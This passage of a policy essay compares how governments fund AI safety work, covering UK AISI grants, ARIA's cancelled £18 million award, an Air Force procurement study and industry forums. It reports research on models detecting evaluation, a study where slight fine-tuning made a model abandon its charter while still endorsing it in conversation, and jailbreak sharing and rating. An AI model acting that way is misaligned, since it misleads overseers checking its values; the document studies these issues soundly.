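Researchers may not have received all of the £27 million yet. AISI pays in arrears and recommended that most projects last between 6 and 24 months, so a two-year project that began in March 2026 will receive its last payment in 2028. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, and the announcements don't make clear whether the £27 million includes them.

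### What the grants have bought

The funded projects draw on fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Several address the gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in the companies' research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI system meant to be safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

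The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study how models detect that someone is testing them. It has promised to publish its benchmarks, code and recipes for training "model organisms", the deliberately misaligned models that Delaney and colleagues found companies had little incentive to build. AISI's own staff also worried that models might detect testing when they tested for sabotage. They could measure this on the latest company models, while the ELLIS group is funded to develop methods that anyone can use.

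Many of the projects are probably still running, but results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It tests a technique in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave, before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations that its later training doesn't cover.

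The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The documents affected what the models did when the two conflicted. In tests of such cases, the first version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

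Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter model now followed its charter only 13 per cent of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A government that had paid for a model with good values, and had checked them by asking the model, would not have noticed the difference.

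The technique also carried over only weakly to rules that the later training left out. The documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to say the technique can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

Governments should want grants to produce results like this one. It is public, other researchers can build on it, and a company selling a model trained this way would have had little reason to pay for it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had reported more encouraging results with related training. The new experiments don't refute those results, because the ship world is artificial and Baines and colleagues had to rely on what companies have published about their methods. Researchers with inside access could check whether the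 same weakness appears in the models companies sell. Another funder also contributed to the paper, so it is hard to say how much of it depended on the Alignment Project.

### When the next round doesn't come

In February, AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. AISI now says on the programme's website that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. The notice contains no explanation for the change.

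A year's delay matters even for research that could take a decade, because research groups hire people on the strength of funding announcements. If a group needs three months to train each new researcher in its methods, one 24-month grant gives it 21 months of productive work. If it instead gets two 12-month grants with a gap between them, and the first researcher leaves for another job, the group has to train a replacement and gets 18 productive months for the same money. That is 14 per cent less, before counting the time spent on recruitment and the second application.

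The programme's terms make this worse for some groups. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, which probably reflects the government's financial year. The grants can pay for a PhD student's work on a project, but they aren't meant to cover a full four-year PhD. A professor who takes on a student with a two-year grant has to find funding for the other two years elsewhere. Large universities can often cover a gap from other funds, but small non-profits and researchers from other fields, whom the programme particularly wanted to attract, are less likely to have such funds.

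A government can keep a grant programme flexible without leaving applicants to guess when the next round will open. AISI has a case for pausing, since it may learn more by waiting for the first 60 projects to produce results than by immediately funding 60 more, and priorities change quickly in AI. But it could still publish the dates of funding rounds two years ahead and choose the topics nearer the time, or set aside money to extend the most promising grants. It could also return to the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down, which its staff had already spent weeks improving.

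### Taking the AI companies' money

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added in February. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while taking money from both companies for its grant fund.

AISI might go easier on a company whose contribution it hopes to renew, and a funder might steer the grants away from research that could embarrass it or help its critics. The seven-member advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Experts in this field often have such ties, and excluding everyone who does would leave AISI with a much weaker board.

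OpenAI replies in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can be funded. At the average of £450,000 per project, the money would pay for about 12 more. OpenAI also argues that the field needs outsiders to pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Renaissance Philanthropy, an independent non-profit, helps administer the grant.

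AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the staff who help applicants don't sit on the panel that assesses them. But its rules for the first round left two gaps. Certain funders could apply extra scoring to a proposal, and any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project. AISI didn't say which funders might use these options, which may have been meant mainly for private investors. AISI could close both gaps by requiring every funder of a research grant to accept the joint panel's scores and give grantees the same right to publish.

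The record so far on funder influence is fairly reassuring. The midtraining study is critical of an approach used by Anthropic, one of the programme's backers. AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra seven months after it announced OpenAI's contribution. These examples don't rule out subtler influence, such as a researcher deciding not to submit a proposal because they thought a funder would dislike it.

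Some critics have the opposite complaint, that the companies give too little. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" compared with spending on AI development, and pointed out that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could have given much more, although a company can't spend its valuation on research. The Alignment Project got several rivals to contribute despite the free-rider problem, but none had to pay a set share.

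The government could avoid the conflict by providing the £5.6 million itself, which would take less than 5 per cent of AISI's extra £120 million. A levy on all large developers would also work, because no company could then threaten to withdraw its share. Until either happens, refusing the money would mean about a dozen fewer projects, which seems worse than accepting a conflict that better rules could largely control.

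### Staff, grants or contracts?

Other governments have divided the work differently. In 2025 the European Commission invited companies and research organisations to bid for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical help on AI safety to its AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Five contracts cover particular risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents. In 2024 Canada announced an AI safety institute with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Much of the institute's research goes through existing bodies, including the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

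| | Money | Who does the work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | An extra £120m, and a £27m grant fund with partners | Its own staff, and researchers with grants | Tests of unreleased models, free testing tools and published research |
| European AI Office | About €9m for the safety tender | Contractors, working for the office's own staff | Risk assessments and testing methods that help the office to enforce the law |
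| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Mostly researchers at existing institutions | Published research, including a share of the Alignment Project |

The budgets aren't directly comparable because the European figure covers one set of contracts and leaves out the AI Office's own staff, while the Canadian figure covers a whole institute. Comparing their methods is more informative.

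The AI Office can order work from contractors partly because it doesn't need developers' goodwill to get access to their models. EU law lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. In Britain, access depends on the relationships AISI has built with developers, which a contractor couldn't easily take over. If Britain gave AISI similar legal powers, AISI could hand more routine testing to outside firms. It would still want its own staff to run some tests, such as those that reveal how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the results would be dangerous if misused.

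The AI Office's six contracts also cover needs it could describe in advance. Permanent staff can more easily follow up surprises such as the cheating in AISI's cyber tests, which is consistent with Hart and colleagues' argument about residual control.

Grants have advantages over in-house staff for open-ended research. No institute could hire Bergemann, Ganguli and Bengio's colleagues all at once, and most wouldn't want to leave their posts, but a grant buys part of their time. Grants also support ideas that AISI's managers might have rejected, and grantees can criticise AISI's tests without risking a job there.

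AISI's grants and its own staff are closer in size than they may seem. If an outside researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £27 million pays for 270 years of work. AISI's technical staff of a little over 100 would take more than two and a half years to work that much. This suggests that stopping the grants for a year is a large cut to the work AISI supports. It doesn't show which is the better purchase, because an hour of a specialist with access to an unreleased model isn't worth the same as an hour of a mathematician.

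The extra £120 million announced in October leans towards staff work. HM Treasury says it is for testing, research and developing technical standards, and doesn't mention grants. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the money came amid growing concern about security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. More spending on secure testing is a sensible response, because no outside group can replace AISI's access. But if AISI also put £13.5 million a year of the new money into grants, it could fund about 30 projects each year at the current average size, and researchers would know that another round was coming.

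## How tightly should the government specify the work?

AISI lets researchers propose their own projects, while the European AI Office tells bidders what it wants. The best evidence on which approach works better comes from the US Air Force, which used both at the same time to buy research from small companies. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares the results.

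US federal agencies pay small companies for research through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. The Air Force's conventional SBIR topics described the product it wanted in detail. One asked for a coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open topics, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

Winners of open topics got about $50,000 for three months' work, and winners of conventional topics got $150,000 for nine months. Both groups could then apply for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype. Government experts judged all proposals on the same three criteria: the technology, the team and the prospects for selling the result.

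### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because the Air Force picks stronger companies, which would probably have done better even without an award. The Air Force added up the evaluators' scores and made awards from the top of the list until the money ran out, so the last winner and the first loser might differ by a single point. Over many such pairs, the award is the most likely cause of any later difference.

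In simplified form, the model is:

Later success = a × (won an award) + b × (won it in an open topic) + adjustments for rank, score and topic

The effect of winning a conventional award is a, and the effect of winning an open one is a + b. Adjusting for topic limits the comparison to companies in the same competition. The estimates were −8.6 percentage points for a and +20.0 for b, so winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract by 11.4 points.

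The method would fail if evaluators could lift a favoured company above the cut-off. That would have been difficult, because three evaluators scored each proposal independently and the cut-off depended on the budget. Howell and colleagues also found no suspicious cluster of companies just above the cut-off.

Their main results cover 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before.

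| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | +7.0 points | −1.4 points |
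| Repeat SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points |

None of the effects of conventional awards is statistically significant at the usual level, though the fall in patents and the rise in repeat awards come close. A larger sample going back to 2003 gives firmer evidence that conventional awards lead to more SBIR awards. The Pentagon dislikes this because some companies rely on SBIR money without ever selling the military anything it uses. Open topics may have avoided the problem partly because they were new.

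The first row matters most to a government buyer, since the military can use SBIR research only through a later contract. Dividing the $50,000 award by 11.4 per cent gives a cost of about $440,000 for each additional company that won such a contract, excluding the larger second awards. But the estimate is imprecise. The 20-point gap between open and conventional awards could plausibly be between 1 and 39 points, and in the larger sample it was 9 points. The study is therefore more reliable about the direction of the difference, which favours open topics, than about its size.

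Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. This gave them access to the losers' names and scores, which the Air Force never publishes.

### Better ideas or different companies?

Nearly 10 per cent of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent of applicants to conventional topics. If this difference in applicants explained the results, the Air Force could have achieved similar results by keeping its detailed topics and recruiting more start-ups.

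The results changed little when Howell and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, size and field of technology. They also looked at 507 companies that had applied to conventional topics before trying an open one. Among these, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, though the effect on venture capital was no longer clear.

Another test compared broad and narrow conventional topics. Howell and colleagues measured a topic's breadth by how much its proposals differed from one another. Winning an award in a narrow topic reduced a company's chance of a later patent by about 3 percentage points, while winning in a broad one raised it by about 4. A government can therefore get some of the benefit by describing a problem more loosely, without accepting every idea. US Department of Energy topics often cover a whole field, such as solar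 hardware and software, and Howell's earlier study found that the department's SBIR awards had strong positive effects.

This is probably because companies knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had never thought to ask for. A small award let them prove the technology's value to an officer who might buy it, and then show investors that they had a possible customer. The defence company Anduril got its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

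None of this is evidence for open-ended forums, because the winners of an open-topic competition still sign a contract, receive money and deliver a report. The narrow losers answered the same open invitation and pitched to the same experts, but they got no money and did worse than the winners. The study measures the effect of the award among applicants who had all answered the invitation, so it can't show that an invitation alone would have achieved anything.

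### Safety work that nobody buys

Venture capital and patents, two of the study's main measures of success, would be poor ways to judge much AI safety work. A good theory of why models deceive people might attract no investors and produce no patents. A patent can even be a drawback for a public good, because it lets the owner charge others for using the method.

The Air Force was also a possible customer for the companies' inventions. Howell and colleagues think such small awards worked largely because they could lead to much larger contracts. Open topics, like the follow-on contracts described earlier, should therefore suit safety products that a government will use itself. A researcher who works out how to secure a free software library has no such customer, so a $50,000 award won't lead to further work unless the government also plans to pay for the next stage.

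A government that copied the Air Force's scoring would make this worse. One of its three criteria was the potential to sell the result, which would favour a chatbot monitor that companies might have built anyway over work that mainly benefits outsiders. A safety funder could instead ask who would use the result if it were free, and what they would need to adopt it.

The finding that officials often don't know what to ask for probably applies better to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on patents and AI safety changes faster than most fields. The advantage of open topics was also larger among companies outside aerospace and defence, so it doesn't seem limited to weapons makers. But those companies also had commercial customers, and nobody has run a similar study on research that has no commercial customers.

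### ARIA cancels an £18 million award

A government can also specify the right work and find a year later that it no longer needs it. This happened to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The programme is based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system always meets its specification. Tests of a program that controls a power grid cover only the situations the testers try, whereas a proof covers every situation in the mathematical model of the grid. Proofs have been too expensive for most software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI can search for proofs much faster,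 and a small, ordinary program can check each one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

| | Original plan | Plan since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and software for describing systems, stating what counts as safe and checking proofs | The same, with more money and a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | £18m for one new non-profit to develop the AI that would use these tools | Cancelled |
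| Applications | Power grids, clinical trials, telecoms and supply chains | Mainly cybersecurity, with a £20m call for proposals |

The £18 million machine-learning award was nearly a third of the budget for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection. He said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would "come online soon by default". He said the decision came very close to the 1 October deadline for applications.

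The technical part of this forecast looks sound. ARIA cites a 2025 test in which general models, given only a specification, wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. They succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Models have improved a lot since then. A new non-profit starting work in 2026 would have had to outpace companies with far more money.

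But besides machine learning, the award was meant to buy an independent organisation with safeguards that better commercial models don't provide. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. Applicants had to explain how the board would put the public interest first, how staff would keep the models from being stolen, and how the organisation would resist pressure to make a profit.

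Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gives another reason for dropping the organisation. She writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely. This is a better reason, since the organisation's main purpose was to build such a gatekeeper, but it is a political judgement and much harder to check than Dalrymple's claim about AI progress.

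### What the revised programme has produced

ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as power grids but let the existing projects finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page from June 2026. When Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, ARIA said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

By late 2026 the programme had mostly produced theory and early models. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 18 theory projects in September, 11 of them still active. Ammann cites an April 2026 paper by two of the researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on how to combine proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and began working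 with industrial partners.

The cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September, but in early December ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the winners "in the coming months". The tools were not due before August 2027. ARIA has not yet reported a verified component protecting a real system, so it is too early to say whether spending the £18 million on tooling is doing more good than funding a new non-profit would have done.

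The choice of tooling reduces the risk that improvements in AI will make the work less valuable. The cancelled organisation would have competed with leading AI models, but tools that check an AI's work become more useful as AI does more work. Dalrymple also expects companies to train models on the open-source toolkit, which would make the models better at using it.

AI progress could still overtake the tools. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If so, agents in late 2027 might rebuild much of the toolkit in a few days. It would be harder for them to get engineers, companies and regulators to agree on one language for stating what "safe" means. Ammann compares the goal to SQL, the standard language for databases, which is valuable largely because so many people use it. ARIA might therefore do better to spend the programme's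 last year getting people to adopt the language than adding features.

DARPA had a similar problem with its AI Cyber Challenge, where company models caught up within about eight months. But DARPA already had its systems by then, while ARIA foresaw the problem before signing a contract.

### One person who can stop a programme

ARIA needed only a few conversations to stop the award. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could halt a selection so late. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose no winner. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved it on a call.

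ARIA can move this fast because, like DARPA, it hires programme directors and gives each of them a budget and broad authority over a field. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) traces the model to 1958, when the US set up DARPA's predecessor, and identifies its two key elements as flexible administration and directors with the power to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. A conventional research council usually chooses projects through a panel and then leaves the researchers alone until they report.

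Azoulay and colleagues describe how the model works but, unlike the Air Force study, do not test its causal effects. They say the model suits only research with a practical mission, on technologies at the start of an "S-curve", in a field where the existing system for developing new ideas works badly. A technology on an S-curve improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures.

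By this standard, the machine-learning award was no longer a good fit by late 2025. General AI models were already on the steep part of the curve, and companies were spending heavily to improve them. Tools for verifying AI-written software at scale were still near the beginning, and fewer people were paying for them. Azoulay and colleagues would presumably expect a good director to move money from general models to verification tools, as Dalrymple did.

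The model relies heavily on one person's judgement. A director who has spent years developing a vision may be slow to see that part of it is obsolete, and even Dalrymple needed a colleague to suggest stopping. ARIA has some checks on this, since outside experts review proposals and directors must justify their choices internally. The choice of successor also matters, because a new director can drop good projects as easily as bad ones. Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, which made the handover easier than it would have been for an outsider.

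The same authority makes the programme less predictable for applicants. ARIA had been inviting teams to apply for the £18 million since early 2025. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals, and other teams could enter at their own expense. Each proposal ran to 30 to 50 pages. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders and, ideally, letters from people willing to join. Companies and universities could apply only by setting up a separate non-profit.

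Suppose four founders each spent three months on an unpaid bid, at £8,000 a month. That would cost them £96,000, and five such teams would lose £480,000. This is less than 3 per cent of the £18 million, so stopping was the right choice if Dalrymple's forecast was correct. Continuing would also have taken more of the applicants' time if ARIA then chose nobody. But the applicants bore the loss while the public kept the savings, and some of them may hesitate to answer ARIA's next call.

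Applying to the cybersecurity call takes much less work. A team that wants to build software submits at most five pages in a single stage. ARIA also warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given round, or close the call early. Applicants therefore lose less if ARIA cancels, though cancellation is no less likely.

### What to fix and what to leave open

The cybersecurity call also shows that a government can specify one part of a programme tightly and leave another open. ARIA wants to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build important software and prove it secure. A "red team", funded with £2 million to £3 million, will try to break what they build.

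The blue teams propose their own targets and receive research grants. One team might write a verified replacement for part of SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. ARIA specifies only what it needs to judge the work. Each team must state what it is protecting against, provide proofs that a computer can check, and publish the specifications and proofs. Teams keep ownership of the software, but ARIA can require them to release it if they have taken no steps to put it to use within a year of finishing.

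The red team gets a service contract with deliverables, acceptance criteria and payments tied to each round of work. ARIA can describe this job in advance because it will need the same service whatever the blue teams build. It needs the red team because a proof covers only what is in the specification, and a specification, like the incomplete contracts discussed earlier, can leave out what matters most.

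Work runs in eight-week rounds. The blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week everyone reviews the results and chooses the next target. If AI makes a target trivial, a team can pick a harder one two months later without a new competition.

How often should a government review a project? A review is worth having if it can prevent enough wasted spending:

Gain from a review = chance that it stops the project × money not yet spent − cost of the review

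This assumes that a project is stopped only when the rest of the money would be wasted. Suppose ARIA had awarded the £18 million and spent it evenly over two years. After eight months, £12 million would be left. If there was a 50 per cent chance that general models had made the work pointless by then, a review would save £6 million on average, minus its own cost. After 20 months only £3 million would be left, and the same review would save £1.5 million. Reviews therefore save the most early on, as long as there is already something to learn from them.

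If a blue team has £3 million for 15 months, a week spent on review costs about £46,000. When £2.5 million is still unspent, the review is worth its cost if it has at least a 2 per cent chance of stopping a project that has become pointless. The same schedule would suit a mathematician badly, since a difficult proof can take years and there may be nothing to show after eight weeks. ARIA (2025) planned to decide only once, after 12 months, whether to continue its main tooling projects, which were due to last 27 to 30 months.

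The Air Force's open topics also included a kind of review. The first award was small and lasted three months, and a company had to compete again for money to build a prototype. This makes it cheaper to accept strange ideas. If a government gives $50,000 to each of 20 teams and then $1 million to the best two, it spends $3 million, of which only $900,000 goes to the other 18.

These cases suggest that a government should fix the specification if it can write a test that only useful work would pass and expects to still need the result when it arrives. The red team's service meets both conditions. Where researchers or companies are likely to know of possibilities that officials don't, the government should let them choose the project, as the Alignment Project does, and fix only how it will judge the results. It should add an early review to any project, open or specified, if general AI models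 are already learning to do what its product does.

Applicants also need to know what would make the government stop funding the work. ARIA had asked bidders for the £18 million to measure how well existing models did each task and to predict how those models would improve. It could have used those measurements to publish a rule, such as cancelling the award if ordinary models reached a certain score before the work began. It could also have promised three months' funding to any team it stopped later. For the £18 million award, that would have cost £2.25 million, much less than the £12 million still unspent after eight months.

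## What have partnership forums produced?

A government that convenes companies instead of paying them can't demand results. Supporters of partnership forums think this is often worth it because meetings are cheap and quick to arrange, and companies may share things with one another that they wouldn't give a contractor. Critics reply that nobody is accountable for what a forum produces, that members can block work they dislike, and that a company may join mainly to look responsible.

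Several forums work on AI safety or the security of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a large research consortium. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which officials and technology companies plan for cyberattacks. AISI and similar bodies abroad have formed an international network. The newest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is an agreement rather than a standing body, although its signatories have promised to meet regularly.

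| | Started | Members | Money | What members have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | February 2024 | More than 280 organisations | A $1,000 annual fee when it began | Sign a research agreement |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Six AI companies | $3m of revenue in its 2025 financial year, and a separate $12m research fund | Have a record on safety and intend to contribute |
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Companies, universities and non-profits | Contributions from companies and foundations | Support its principles |
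| International network | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | More than $11m pledged for research | Nothing binding |
| JCDC | August 2021 | Government agencies and technology companies | Part of CISA's budget | Nothing binding |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies | Companies pay their own costs | Keep voluntary commitments |

### What members put in

Partnership forums cost governments very little. According to VentureBeat, members of the NIST consortium had to pay $1,000 a year. With 290 members, that comes to $290,000, perhaps enough for two researchers. Members also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a US agency can lend staff and equipment to its partners but can't pay them.

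Members bear most of the cost of the work. If each of the 290 members sent two people for one day a month, at $800 per person per day, they would spend about $5.6 million a year in total, or $19,200 each. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a small campaign group might have to choose between attending meetings and doing its own research.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Split evenly among the member companies, the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 each. Between 55 and 61 per cent of the Forum's spending went on programmes, and most of the rest on administration. With this budget, the Forum can write guidance and organise meetings, but it couldn't pay for anything like DARPA's contest.

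Forums can also start quickly. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, as Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported. Five days later, four of those companies launched the Frontier Model Forum. They then took 20 months to agree on how to share sensitive information, one of the Forum's founding tasks.

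### What companies tell each other

What the forums have produced can be sorted into four kinds of output.

| | Shared information | Guidance | Commitments | Research and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium | Findings presented to members | A template for reporting risks | Research agreements | Work on testing methods |
| Frontier Model Forum | A private exchange between members | Briefs, technical reports and a scale for rating jailbreaks | An agreement to share information | Tests paid for by its research fund |
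| Partnership on AI | A public database of incidents | Practices for AI-generated media | Pledges to follow those practices | The database itself |
| International network | Results of joint tests | Lessons on how to run tests | Research pledges | Joint tests |
| JCDC | Voluntary reports | A playbook for AI incidents | None | Practice exercises |
| White House Accord | None yet | Company standards due in January 2027 | Five, with dates | None |

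An AI company knows of weaknesses in its models that outsiders can't easily discover, and it would hesitate to reveal them to a contractor who might later work for a rival. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share this kind of information with one another. The agreement covers flaws in a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

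According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may discuss. A government would struggle to buy this information through a contract, because no supplier owns all the companies' secrets. But it can get some of it through its own laboratory, as Britain does through AISI.

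The Forum reports that the exchange has helped its members make their models safer, but it hasn't published the number of reports or an example of a weakness that one company fixed because another had warned it. As of February, it planned a pilot for sharing with other AI companies but had not begun, so the reports are still a club good, available only to members. In June, the Forum's executive director told Congress of the need for trusted channels from industry to the public and policymakers (Meserole 2026), but so far the only working channel for the most sensitive material is between members.

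Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether voluntary sharing is growing or shrinking. CISA runs a service, separate from the JCDC, that lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, such as an attacker's internet address. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of these indicators fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed part of the drop to one federal partner that had stopped contributing. In September 2025, the inspector general for the department that includes CISA recommended that the agency decide whether to keep the service (DHS OIG, 2025).

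The public knows about this decline because a 2015 law requires inspectors general to report to Congress on cyber information sharing every two years. The Frontier Model Forum is private and has no inspector general, but it could publish how many reports its members send, how many lead to a fix and how long the fixes take, without revealing any jailbreaks. A large number of reports wouldn't prove that they were useful, as curl's experience with its bug bounty suggests, but a fall of 93 per cent would at least give people reason to ask why.

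The JCDC's main published work on AI is a playbook, released in January 2025, that explains how companies can report AI security incidents to the government and to each other. Companies are not required to report. The playbook followed two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to such an incident.

In 2020 the Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A separate non-profit later took it over. Anyone can search the database or submit a case. Many entries come from news stories, so the database doesn't depend on companies reporting their own failures, but it misses the failures they keep quiet.

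### Guidance and common tests

Forums should be well suited to agreeing on common methods, such as the incident-report formats in the earlier example. The NIST consortium initially drew more than 600 letters from organisations that wanted to take part, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). At its first in-person meeting in December 2024, members presented findings on a voluntary template for reporting risks, on measuring whether AI models help people make chemical or biological weapons, and on safeguards against misuse, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. These were useful steps towards standards, but none was a finished standard that a company could adopt.

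In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its aims to include innovation and the use of American AI. FedScoop saw this as part of a trend away from safety. In July NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities should "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests they had slowed considerably before then. The consortium now has six task groups, including one that will write early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies to develop and another that restarts the earlier work on chemical and biological security.

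No member had promised to finish a standard by a certain date, so nobody was in breach when the work slowed. In a consortium, work can stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Governments abandon contracts too, but they usually have to tell the supplier and may have to pay compensation.

The Frontier Model Forum has been more productive. Between July 2024 and May 2025 it published guidance on securing models, on testing them for dangerous knowledge of biology and on how much of the results to make public. It has also published four technical reports on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The Forum probably did more to make the companies' frameworks comparable than to get companies to start writing them. Its executive director credits it with a "key role in pioneering" the frameworks,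 but Anthropic published one in September 2023, when the Forum was less than two months old and hadn't yet announced a director.

The Frontier Model Forum's latest product is a common method for rating jailbreaks. Such a method can help because security researchers may report dozens of jailbreaks to a company, and the most alarming one isn't always the most dangerous. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain a well-known hacking technique matters less than one that lets a beginner run a complete attack by pasting in a paragraph of text. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating based on four things: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

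If companies rate jailbreaks in the same way, they can agree on which to fix first. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and the public can comment on the first version of the rating system until 21 December 2026. It is too early to know whether anyone outside the Forum will use it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all praised the system in the announcement, but none promised to publish its own ratings.

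The Partnership on AI has a clearer record of getting others to adopt its guidance. In 2023 it published practices for people who make or distribute AI-generated images, audio and video, and the first organisations to sign up included OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. Supporters also agreed to provide case studies of how they applied the practices, which outsiders can check.

The international network of safety institutes helps governments compare their tests of AI models, a service that no single government could buy. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to learn how much the results depended on how they ran the tests. If British testers find a model safe and Japanese testers find it dangerous, the two institutes need to know whether they tested it differently. The network needs little money of its own because public employees do the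 testing, but it depends on laboratories that governments had already paid for.

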